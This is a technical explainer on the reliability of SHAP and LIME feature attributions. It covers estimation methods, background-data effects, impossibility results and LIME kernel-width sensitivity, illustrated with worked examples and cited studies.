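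Researchers have only recently explained why pairing works so well. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split v into a part that changes sign when the revealed and hidden features are swapped and a part that stays the same. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the part that changes sign, and that pairing removes the other part. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. That is why three pairs sufficed for the example model, whose only interaction involves two features. Interactions among more than two features still cause errors when the software samples sets. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, adds terms for those that seem important, and it was the most accurate in their benchmark when it could evaluate many sets.

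*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling improves KernelSHAP and that the paired estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so analysts can attach standard errors to them. Pairing does not automatically improve every estimator, and *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition under which pairing lowers the error of the method it proposes.

Accuracy also depends on how often each set size is sampled. With 20 features, the standard weights make one-feature sets about five times as likely to be drawn as ten-feature sets. A newer scheme, leverage-score sampling, draws all sizes equally often, and *PolySHAP* reports that it can be more effective. *Adalina* derives an optimum for its own framework that lies between the standard weights and leverage-score sampling.

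### TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes SHAP values from the structure of the trees instead of sampling sets of features. A tree sends a case through a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Additivity lets TreeSHAP compute the values for each tree separately and add them up. TreeSHAP has an interventional and a path-dependent variant.

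Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values by comparing the case with one background row at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the steps. If the case and the row would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise, it follows both and records which features must come from the case and which from the row to reach each leaf. It then adds the leaf's value to those features' scores, using Shapley weights. The result is exact for the chosen background rows, but running time grows in proportion to their number.

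Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. At a split on a revealed feature, it follows the case's branch. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. Its designers meant this to approximate conditional SHAP, but Filom and colleagues show that it generally matches neither conditional nor marginal SHAP, however large the dataset. They also construct two trees that compute the same function, yet for some inputs the method ranks a different feature first in each tree.

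*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) has a similar example, and its proportions of training rows make the problem easy to check by hand. Suppose that, of 100 loan applicants, 60 have high income and high savings, 10 have only high income, 10 have only high savings, and 20 have neither. A model returns 1 for applicants with both and 0 for everyone else, so its average output is 0.6. A tree can produce these outputs by splitting first on either income or savings.

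Suppose an applicant has high income and high savings, and the tree splits on income first. If only income is revealed, the tree follows the high-income branch, where 60 of the 70 applicants have high savings, so v is 0.86. If only savings is revealed, the tree averages over income at the first split, where 70 of the 100 applicants have high income, so v is 0.7. Income therefore scores (0.26 + 0.3)/2 = 0.28, and savings scores (0.1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.12. With the tree that splits on savings first, income scores 0.12 and savings scores 0.28.

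| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, income split first | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, savings split first | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Marginal SHAP, either tree | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Conditional SHAP, either tree | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The choice of variant can still make little difference on average. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, averaged SHAP values into one curve per feature and tested how well the sum of the curves reproduced the model's outputs on new data. Across 13 real datasets, the share of variance explained differed by 0.0004 between the variants. But averaging can hide individual cases in which the variants rank two features in a different order, which matters when a refused applicant receives the scores for her own case.

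### Choosing the background data

The scores compare the case with the background data, so they depend on which background the analyst uses. In the example model, x3 and x4 share the product's contribution equally because both average 0 in the background. If the analyst used only background rows where x4 is 1, revealing x3 would add the full 1 in every order, and revealing x4 would add nothing. The scores for the same model and case would then be 1 for x3 and 0 for x4, and both sets of scores would be correct for their own background.

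A small random background sample introduces error even when the analyst has chosen the population. The marginal score of x1 in the example is 2 × (1 − m), where m is the average of x1 in the background. With 100 random rows, m is typically off by 0.1, so the score is off by 0.2, even if the software evaluates every set of features. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows. The features x3 and x4 have equal true scores, but with 100 rows one will usually score about 0.1 higher than the other by chance.

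In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice of background rows changes the explanation of a real prediction. They kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times with different samples of 100 background rows, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed across the five runs in 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases. Because the dataset has only ten features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every set of features, so the differences probably came from the background rows. On two smaller datasets, the figures were 8.1% (German Credit) and 11.4% (Diabetes).

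Feature rankings could change between SHAP runs even for confident predictions. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant was unusual. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Still, a lender that ran SHAP only once could not tell whether an applicant's ranking was stable.

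Using more rows makes the results more consistent between runs, but the improvement is slow. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs put different features in the top three in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. More rows also require more computation. Explaining the 9,000 cases once with 100 rows and 1,024 sets requires running the model more than 900 million times, which took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Filom and colleagues cite the TreeSHAP documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows. For ensembles of symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node of a level, they avoid the trade-off by computing a table of scores from the whole training set in advance.

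A popular shortcut is to summarise the data with the centres of k-means clusters. This makes repeated runs agree, but it also changes the SHAP values, because a model's average output over a population can differ from its output at the population's centre. For a model that returns x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1 but the output at the centre is 0. Hwang and colleagues explained a decision tree using k-means centres and using random rows, and compared both with explanations based on the full training data. The top three features differed in 89% of comparisons for k-means and 6% for random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore not a good reason to prefer k-means.

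*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead used background rows similar to the case. This reduced the variability of KernelSHAP scores across anomalies by 35.7% for a medical clinic's data, but the results for a retail store were mixed. Scores computed this way explain why a case differs from similar cases, so their lower variability doesn't make them better estimates of why it differs from the whole dataset.

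### From single cases to a global ranking

To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values of each feature. A plain average would be useless because positive and negative marginal SHAP values tend to cancel. In the example model, the SHAP value of x1 is 2·x1, which averages 0 even though x1 matters most. Its average absolute value is 1.60. If x3 and x4 are also normally distributed, their average absolute values are 0.32 each, and that of x2 is 0.

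Averaging absolute SHAP values hides the direction of a feature's effect and how the effect varies across cases. A feature that adds 2 to the output for 5% of applicants and nothing for the rest gets a global score of 0.1, the same as a feature that shifts every prediction by 0.1. For this reason, the guarantor's house from the earlier credit example could fall near the bottom of a global ranking. The ranking also reflects SHAP's equal split of interactions. Setting x3 to its average of 0 removes the whole product and changes the output by 0.64 on average, twice x3's global score.

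Global rankings are usually much more stable than explanations of single cases. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, varied the background from 50 to 200 rows and found that KernelSHAP's global rankings hardly changed. This may be because changes in individual scores largely cancel out in the global average. In the example model, if the background's average x1 is 0.1 too high, every score of x1 falls by 0.2. This shrinks the positive scores and makes the negative ones more negative, so the average absolute score hardly changes. A stable global ranking therefore doesn't mean that any one applicant's scores are stable.

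The number of cases averaged also matters. *φ-Table* (2025) compared rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained cases with a reference based on up to 600, and found that, in its setting, the rankings were already stable at the small sizes.

### Implementation errors that change the answer

A common mistake is to explain the wrong output scale. A classifier's output can be a probability p or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Selbæk and Hammer warn that TreeSHAP explains the probability for scikit-learn's tree classifiers, while boosted ensembles generally sum their trees in log-odds. An analyst who mistakes a SHAP value of 0.2 on the probability scale for log-odds would think it moves a 50% prediction by about five percentage points instead of twenty.

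The choice between the log-odds and probability scales can also reverse a global ranking of features. Raising the log-odds from 3 to 5 raises the probability by only 0.04, while raising them from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.23. A feature that mostly affects applicants who are almost certain to default can therefore rank high on the log-odds scale and low on the probability scale.

The SHAP values for a prediction plus the model's average output should equal the model's output on the intended scale. Checking this sum catches values computed on the wrong scale, but passing is weak evidence that the individual values are right, since any values with the same total would also pass.

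A random forest can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so an analyst who converts its probabilities to log-odds has to cap them. In one of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets, 60% of predictions were 0 or 1, and the cap largely determined how much the outputs varied. They recommend reporting the share of such predictions.

A categorical feature causes trouble when software converts it into several yes-or-no columns, such as one for each occupation. KernelSHAP may then reveal and hide the columns separately, creating applicants with two occupations or none. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by treating the conversion as part of the model, so SHAP treats occupation as a single feature.

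Some KernelSHAP settings force most scores to zero, so a zero from such a run does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Hwang and colleagues used a setting that keeps only ten non-zero scores per case on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features. Of the features that at least one of two runs kept, both runs kept only about 35% on average.

Fixing the random seed may not make a run repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that when KernelSHAP samples only some of the feature sets, its seed setting does not control all of the randomness. An analyst has to run the software several times to see how much the scores vary.

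## What can be inferred from a SHAP value

People can misinterpret even an exactly calculated SHAP value. They often wrongly assume that a positive value means raising the feature would raise the output, or that a value of zero means the model ignores the feature.

In the example model, a feature's SHAP value does not show how the output would change if the feature were raised. At x = (1, 1, −1, −1), the product of x3 and x4 is 1, so x3 has a SHAP value of 0.5, but raising x3 would lower the output because x4 is negative. When x1 is 0, which is its average, its SHAP value is 0, but raising it by one unit would raise the output by 2.

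Published research relies on such readings. Liu and colleagues (2021), for example, studied how dropping eligibility criteria would affect the results of cancer trials. They concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite this study to show why such conclusions matter and prove that they can be no better than guesses.

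### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The problem occurs even in a model with one feature. Suppose the feature takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and the case to explain has the value 4. The feature's SHAP value is the model's output at 4 minus its average output.

| Model | Output at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Average | SHAP value at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
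| B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | −2 |

Near the case, model A rises, B falls and C is flat, but all three have a score of 2. Models A, D and E behave identically near the case but have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their outputs differ only when the input is 1 or 2, and those differences change the average used to compute the score.

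Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity, as they define it, means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the case being explained.

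A user's question about a model can be treated as a hypothesis test, in which the user sees the scores for one case and must decide between two behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as a feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The test's specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Each is the worst case over all models with that behaviour. If the user ignores the scores and guesses, the two add up to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and guessing "falling" 80% of the time gives a specificity of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.8.

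The theorem is that no test based on the scores can achieve a total above 1. It needs two assumptions:

- **The background data.** Some of the feature's background values must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case. A single training row can be enough.
- **The model class.** It must include functions that behave in the chosen way near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy this. Linear models do not.

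The proof works much like the table. For any behaviour near the case and any target score, it constructs a model that uses only one feature. The model follows the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues as a straight line outside it. Changing the line's slope changes the model's average output without affecting the neighbourhood. By completeness and linearity, the feature's score is the output at the case minus this average, so some slope produces the target score. Repeating the construction with the same target score, once for a model that rises near the case and once for one that falls, gives two models that no test based on their scores can tell apart.

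The theorem is sometimes misreported. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties. The paper's own theorem concerns retrained models with correlated features.

Making the neighbourhood smaller doesn't help SHAP, because distant outputs still affect the average. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the case, succeeds when the neighbourhood is small enough. Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over a simple family of one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable background data, the SHAP value at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a background with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the SHAP value is −0.75 but the slope is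 +1.

### Tests on trained networks

Training might tend to produce models for which the scores are more informative than the theorem suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifiers' average accuracies ranged from 80% to 100%.

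The experiment used 20 test cases from each dataset. It moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and ten were sampled. The experiment then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and if the output varied more than in 80% of comparable trials. For the tabular data, SHAP values were estimated from 100 background rows and 500 feature sets.

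SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was comparable to guessing on the image datasets.

The first task put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage because it predicted the direction by comparing the score with a threshold, without considering whether the feature was above or below its average. Even for a linear model, this would work only about half the time if values were equally likely to fall on either side of the average. Yet for a linear model, dividing the SHAP score by the feature's value minus its average gives the exact slope.

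The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. It generally did better when the reference input had every feature at its minimum rather than its average. With the minimum as the reference, no feature is below its reference value, so the sign of the score is a better guide to the direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading the sign of a SHAP value as a direction, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction. The theorem doesn't have this limitation, because the tests it covers can use the case and the background.

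### Querying the model directly

Someone who wants to know how the output responds to a feature can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and show that it is reliable if the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 as the feature rises by up to 0.05. If the output changes by at least 0.01 anywhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. A random query then has at least a one-in-five chance of finding a difference, so eleven queries all miss it less than 10% of the time. There are no false positives, because a model that doesn't depend on the feature gives the same output every time.

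The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a similar change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. They acknowledge that this is inefficient for models with a simple structure.

Tree ensembles have no maximum rate of change because their outputs jump. But when only one feature varies, the jumps can occur only at the trees' thresholds for that feature. Querying the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, once below the lowest and once above the highest therefore gives its output across the feature's whole range.

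These queries can still create off-data inputs when the feature is correlated with others.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to SHAP on different grounds. They start from sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at the case's values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

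One of their examples is a function of four yes-or-no features, which could describe an alarm with three sensors and a power switch. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly two sensors are triggered. In the case to explain, the switch is on and all three sensors are triggered, so the alarm is silent. Fixing all three sensors as triggered guarantees silence whether the switch is on or off, and no set of features that leaves out a sensor guarantees it. The sensors are therefore relevant, but the switch is not.

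If all 16 combinations are equally likely, each sensor has a SHAP value of −0.12 and the switch has 0.17, the largest in absolute terms. The switch's value is so large because revealing that it is on doubles the expected output, unless all three sensors have already been revealed. Someone who took the input with the largest value to be the main reason for the silence would blame the switch, but turning it off would leave the alarm silent.

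The positive score makes sense because having the switch on makes the alarm more likely to sound in general. Although the switch is "irrelevant" to this prediction, the model still uses it. If one sensor were not triggered, the switch would determine whether the alarm sounded. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that the researchers who introduced Shapley explanations promised a zero for features with "no influence on the prediction". That promise holds for features the model ignores, but not for features that are irrelevant only to one prediction.

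A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of zero. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 4 or 7 if they study arts, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban household, and 0 otherwise. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, but its SHAP value is 0 because it raises the prediction in some comparisons and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel exactly. Changing the 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 moves honours status from last to first in the SHAP ranking, although the model's predictions for honours students stay the same.

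These examples are artificial, but the problem is not rare. Marques-Silva and Huang found that in more than 55% of all non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one for some inputs. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature ranks first for some inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports such misrankings for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (about a fifth) to a published medical decision tree with nine features, though many of those inputs may be rare among real patients.

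### Scores based on sufficient sets

The same researchers later proposed a correction that keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*). The new payoff v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the alarm example, each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0.

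With the new scores, the notice to the earlier applicant with a past default and a bankruptcy would also still list both reasons, since each scores 1/2. For numerical outputs, the user chooses how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction.

But the new scores discard the size of each effect. In the example model, the output is only sure to stay near 3 if x1, x3 and x4 are all fixed, because any of them left free could take a value that moves it away. All three therefore score 1/3, although setting x1 to its average changes the output by 2 and setting x3 to its average changes it by 1. A single extreme combination of feature values can also make a feature count as relevant, even if it never occurs in real data.

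Létoffé and colleagues show that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for some Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently. They also offer a fix that takes less computation, which is to run the existing SHAP software on a function that returns 1 when the model's prediction matches the prediction for the case being explained and 0 otherwise. Across six small decision trees, this reduced the number of inputs with misranked features from 43 to 0. It cannot help with the alarm, because the alarm's output is already a yes or no.

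Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show that misleading SHAP values also occur in continuous models. On 11 datasets, they compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the new scores by checking for sufficiency among sampled inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement between the two methods' top five features ranged from 0 for MNIST to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the results for iris and some of the other small datasets. The two methods also measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

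### Which inferences hold

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the main findings of many publications that use SHAP need to be reassessed. That is reasonable for findings that treat a SHAP value as a local direction or as a guarantee. But SHAP values do correctly measure what they are defined to measure, which is each feature's contribution, averaged over background rows and feature orderings, to the gap between this prediction and the average one.

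The impossibility theorem concerns the scores of a single case, so it doesn't rule out learning from the scores of many cases. It doesn't cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result could be proved for it. It also doesn't establish how often trained models resemble the ones in the proof.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that marginal SHAP gives zero to any feature the model ignores, as the dummy axiom requires. A non-zero marginal score therefore shows that the model uses the feature, but a zero score does not necessarily show that the model ignores it. Conditional SHAP can give a non-zero score even to a feature the model ignores.

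The table below applies to exact marginal SHAP values. An additive model is a sum of one-feature functions, which may be curved.

| Inference | Linear model | Additive model | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the output minus the average output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A non-zero score means the model uses the feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A zero score means the model ignores the feature | Only if the feature is not at its average | No | No |
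| A zero score in every possible case means the model ignores the feature | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the features are independent |
| A positive score means that raising the feature raises the output | Only if the feature is above its average | No | No |
| The score is the average fall in output when background values replace this feature alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The difference between a feature's scores in two cases is the effect of changing it from one value to the other | Yes | Yes | No |

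As the last row shows, comparing a feature's scores at two values reveals the direction of its effect in an additive model. In the one-feature table, models A and B both give a score of 2 at the value 4, but at the value 5, A gives 3 and B gives 1, so A rises and B falls. This method is unreliable when features interact. In the example model with x4 = 1, changing x3 from 1 to −1 lowers its score by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, but lowers the output by 2.

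## Computing a LIME explanation and choosing its neighbourhood

LIME, unlike SHAP, is meant to describe how the model behaves near a single case. A few settings determine what counts as near, and changing them can reduce a feature's score to zero or reverse its sign.

### The algorithm

For a table of numerical features, LIME takes five steps:

1. Draw a few thousand artificial cases, called samples, at random.
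2. Run the model on each sample.
3. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the case.
4. Fit a linear formula, called the surrogate, to the model's outputs, counting heavier samples more.
5. Report the surrogate's coefficients, largest first.

The fourth step finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ × [ f(xᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d ]² + λ × (β₁² + … + β_d²)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sample, πᵢ is its weight, and zᵢⱼ is the surrogate's input for feature j, which can use the feature's value or the answer to a yes-or-no question. The first part is the weighted squared error, and the second is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. KernelSHAP solves a similar regression, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

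Sample i has weight πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/2w²), where Dᵢ is its distance from the case and w is the kernel width. The weight is 0.61 at distance w and 0.01 at distance 3w.

### The default settings

The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults for tables, except the size of the penalty, which comes from scikit-learn:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 |
| Form of a numerical feature | Whether it falls in the same quarter of the training data as the case |
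| Centre of the samples, if the quarters are off | The average of the training data |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √d |
| Ridge penalty λ | 1 |
| Features in the explanation | At most 10 |

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default width as √(0.75d), and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 0.75. The package's documentation and a copy of its source code, *lime tabular*, both give 0.75√d. With four features, the width is therefore 1.5, and w² is 2.25.

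By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training cases. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value within that bin. The surrogate's inputs indicate only whether each value falls in the same bin as in the case being explained, and the sample's distance from that case depends only on how many values fall in a different bin.

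In the example model, a value of 1 falls in the top bin, which starts at about 0.67. If the training data are normally distributed, the default scores at x = (1, 1, 1, 1) are about 3.67 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.15 each for x3 and x4. Samples in the top bin have an average x1 of about 1.38, and the others average −0.46. The model doubles this difference of 1.84, which accounts for the score of x1. For x3, the same difference is multiplied by the weighted average of x4 over the samples. That average is only 0.08, because at this width the weights are only slightly higher for samples in the case's own bin. So x1 scores about 25 times as much as x3, although setting x1 to its average changes the output only twice as much as setting x3 to its average.

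Garreau and von Luxburg point out that cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation. The example model outputs 3 for the case (1, 1, 1, 1) and 15 for (3, 3, 3, 3), but both cases get the same default scores. Conversely, lowering x1 from 0.68 to 0.66 crosses a bin boundary, which cuts the score of x1 from 3.67 to about 0.88 even though the output changes by only 0.04.

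### The example model at different kernel widths

Without bins, the example model is simple enough to solve exactly. The surrogate then uses the features' values in standard deviations, so its coefficients are slopes. LIME draws each feature independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying this distribution by the weights around x = (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the neighbourhood in which the surrogate is fitted, another normal distribution where each feature has mean 1/(1 + w²) and variance w²/(1 + w²). At the default width, the neighbourhood is centred at 0.31 for every feature, closer to the average of the data than to the case.

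Since 2·x1 is already linear, x1 gets a slope of 2 at every width, and x2 gets 0. The product x3·x4 is not linear, and its best linear fit has a slope in x3 equal to the average of x4 in the neighbourhood, which is 1/(1 + w²). The table shows results for unlimited samples and no penalty. R² is the share of the output's weighted variance that the surrogate reproduces.

| Kernel width | Slope for x3 | Surrogate's output at the case (model: 3) | R² |
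|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 (default) | 0.31 | 2.52 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.19 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same model, whose slope in x3 at the case is 1, and each coefficient is correct for its own neighbourhood. When LIME samples a smooth model in this way, each coefficient is the model's average slope over the neighbourhood. A narrow kernel gives the slope at the case, while a wide one gives the average slope over the whole distribution, which is 0 for x3.

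The default width grows with the number of columns, so columns that the model ignores still affect the result. Adding 16 unused, independent columns to the example's data raises the width from 1.5 to 3.35 and lowers the slope for x3 from 0.31 to 0.08. For a table with dozens of columns, the default neighbourhood covers nearly the whole dataset.

Changing the width can also reverse a coefficient's sign, according to the documentation of ELI5, another Python library for explaining models. If the example model were 2·x1 + x3·(x4 − 0.5), raising x3 by one unit at the case would raise the output by 0.5. LIME's slope for x3 would be 1/(1 + w²) − 0.5, which is positive for widths below 1, zero at 1 and −0.19 at the default. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that coefficients can also be zero at particular widths when LIME bins the inputs.

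One option in the library centres the samples on the case. In the original example model, x4 then averages 1 in every neighbourhood, so the slope for x3 is 1 at every width. The width could still matter for a model that curves in a single feature. According to the code, the option has no effect while the bins are on.

LIME draws each feature separately wherever it centres its samples, so it ignores correlations. In the example, x1 and x2 differ by more than 1.34 (three standard deviations of the difference) in about 0.3% of the real data, but in about a third of LIME's samples when it doesn't use bins. LIME's coefficients therefore depend on inputs unlike the real data, as marginal SHAP values do.

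LIME's slopes and SHAP values are on different scales, so to compare them, Selbæk and Hammer multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its average. If the slope is per standard deviation, the distance must also be measured in standard deviations. In the example, the resulting contributions are 2, 0, 0.31 and 0.31. They add up to 2.62 instead of 3 because LIME's regression does not enforce the efficiency axiom.

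### What the proofs guarantee

Garreau and von Luxburg analyse the default version for tables, with bins. They prove that if the model's output is bounded and there is no penalty, the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for those values. For a very wide kernel, the formula reduces to

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j is in the case's bin − average output over all samples)

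where p is the number of bins. With four bins, this gives x1 a score of 4/3 × 2.75 = 3.67, the same as at the default width. It gives x3 a score of 0, because the average output is 0 whichever bin x3 is in.

They also prove three reassuring properties. LIME's coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of its coefficients for each model. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's own.

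However, the factor of proportionality depends on the feature's bin, so comparing a linear model's scores with each other can still be misleading. For example, suppose the model is x1 + x2, with independent features, and x1 is in the top bin while x2 is just above its average. Both features have a slope of 1, but x1 scores 1.84 and x2 scores 0.44, because the scores reflect how unusual each value is as well as how strongly the model responds to it.

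Garreau and von Luxburg find that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models made of decision trees. The bins can cause these. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x1 is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and the input being explained has x1 = 1. The output is 0, yet LIME gives "x1 > 0.67" a score of about +0.36, because about 36% of the samples in the top bin exceed 1.5. A reader would conclude that the value of x1 had raised this prediction, when it is too low to do so.

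### A good fit does not make the coefficients right

The library returns R² with each explanation, but a high value doesn't show that the coefficients are correct. In the table of kernel widths, R² never falls below 0.80, even when the slope for x3 is almost zero. Because 2·x1 accounts for most of the variation in the output, a surrogate can miss x3 and x4 entirely and still fit well.

LIME's coefficients can be right even when the surrogate fits poorly. For the model 2·x1 with default settings, R² is only 0.61 however many samples LIME draws, because a yes-or-no variable cannot follow a straight line. The explanation still correctly shows that only x1 matters. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), proves for a simplified version of LIME that the coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, and that the surrogate's error near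 the case generally stays above zero.

R² measures the surrogate's fit across the whole neighbourhood, so querying the model directly is a better check on a single coefficient at the case being explained. In the example, raising x3 from 1 to 1.1 raises the model's output by 0.1, but the default surrogate without bins predicts a rise of 0.03.

### Variation between runs

Because the samples are random, two runs with the same settings give different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore usually run LIME 100 times on each case and plot the spread. For the example model with default settings, the score of x3 has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. The score of x2 varies by about the same amount around 0, so x2 ranks above x3 in roughly one run in twelve, even though the model ignores x2.

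The bins cause much of this noise. They capture only part of the effect of x1, and the rest acts as random error in every other feature's score. Without bins, the slope for x3 has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but reducing the standard deviation of x3's default score to 0.01 would take about 200,000. Mathematical guarantees don't help much in choosing the number. For a version of LIME in which every feature is a yes-or-no variable, *GLIME* (2023) proves that stable coefficients need no more than a number of samples proportional to d⁵ × 2^(4d) × e^(4/w²), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and w is the width. Going from four features to five multiplies this number by about 50, and halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000.

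These sample sizes are sure to be enough, but far smaller ones may do. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound requires more than 10¹⁷ samples to bring the example's default coefficients within 0.1 of their limits with 95% probability. Judging by the variances in the example, about 20,000 would be enough. Repeating the run a few times is a more practical way to tell whether the sample is large enough.

Stability indices summarise such repeated runs in a single number. One kind measures how often the runs select the same features, and another measures how often their confidence intervals for a coefficient overlap. Both can detect sampling noise but not an unsuitable neighbourhood. For example, with a width of 10 and enough samples, every run without bins on the example model would give a slope close to zero for x3.

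### Narrow kernels and s-LIME

A very narrow kernel, the obvious choice for learning the slope at the case, can reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel and colleagues found this at a width of 0.1 when they explained a random forest trained to classify wines, with LIME's binning turned off. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate never explained more than about 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

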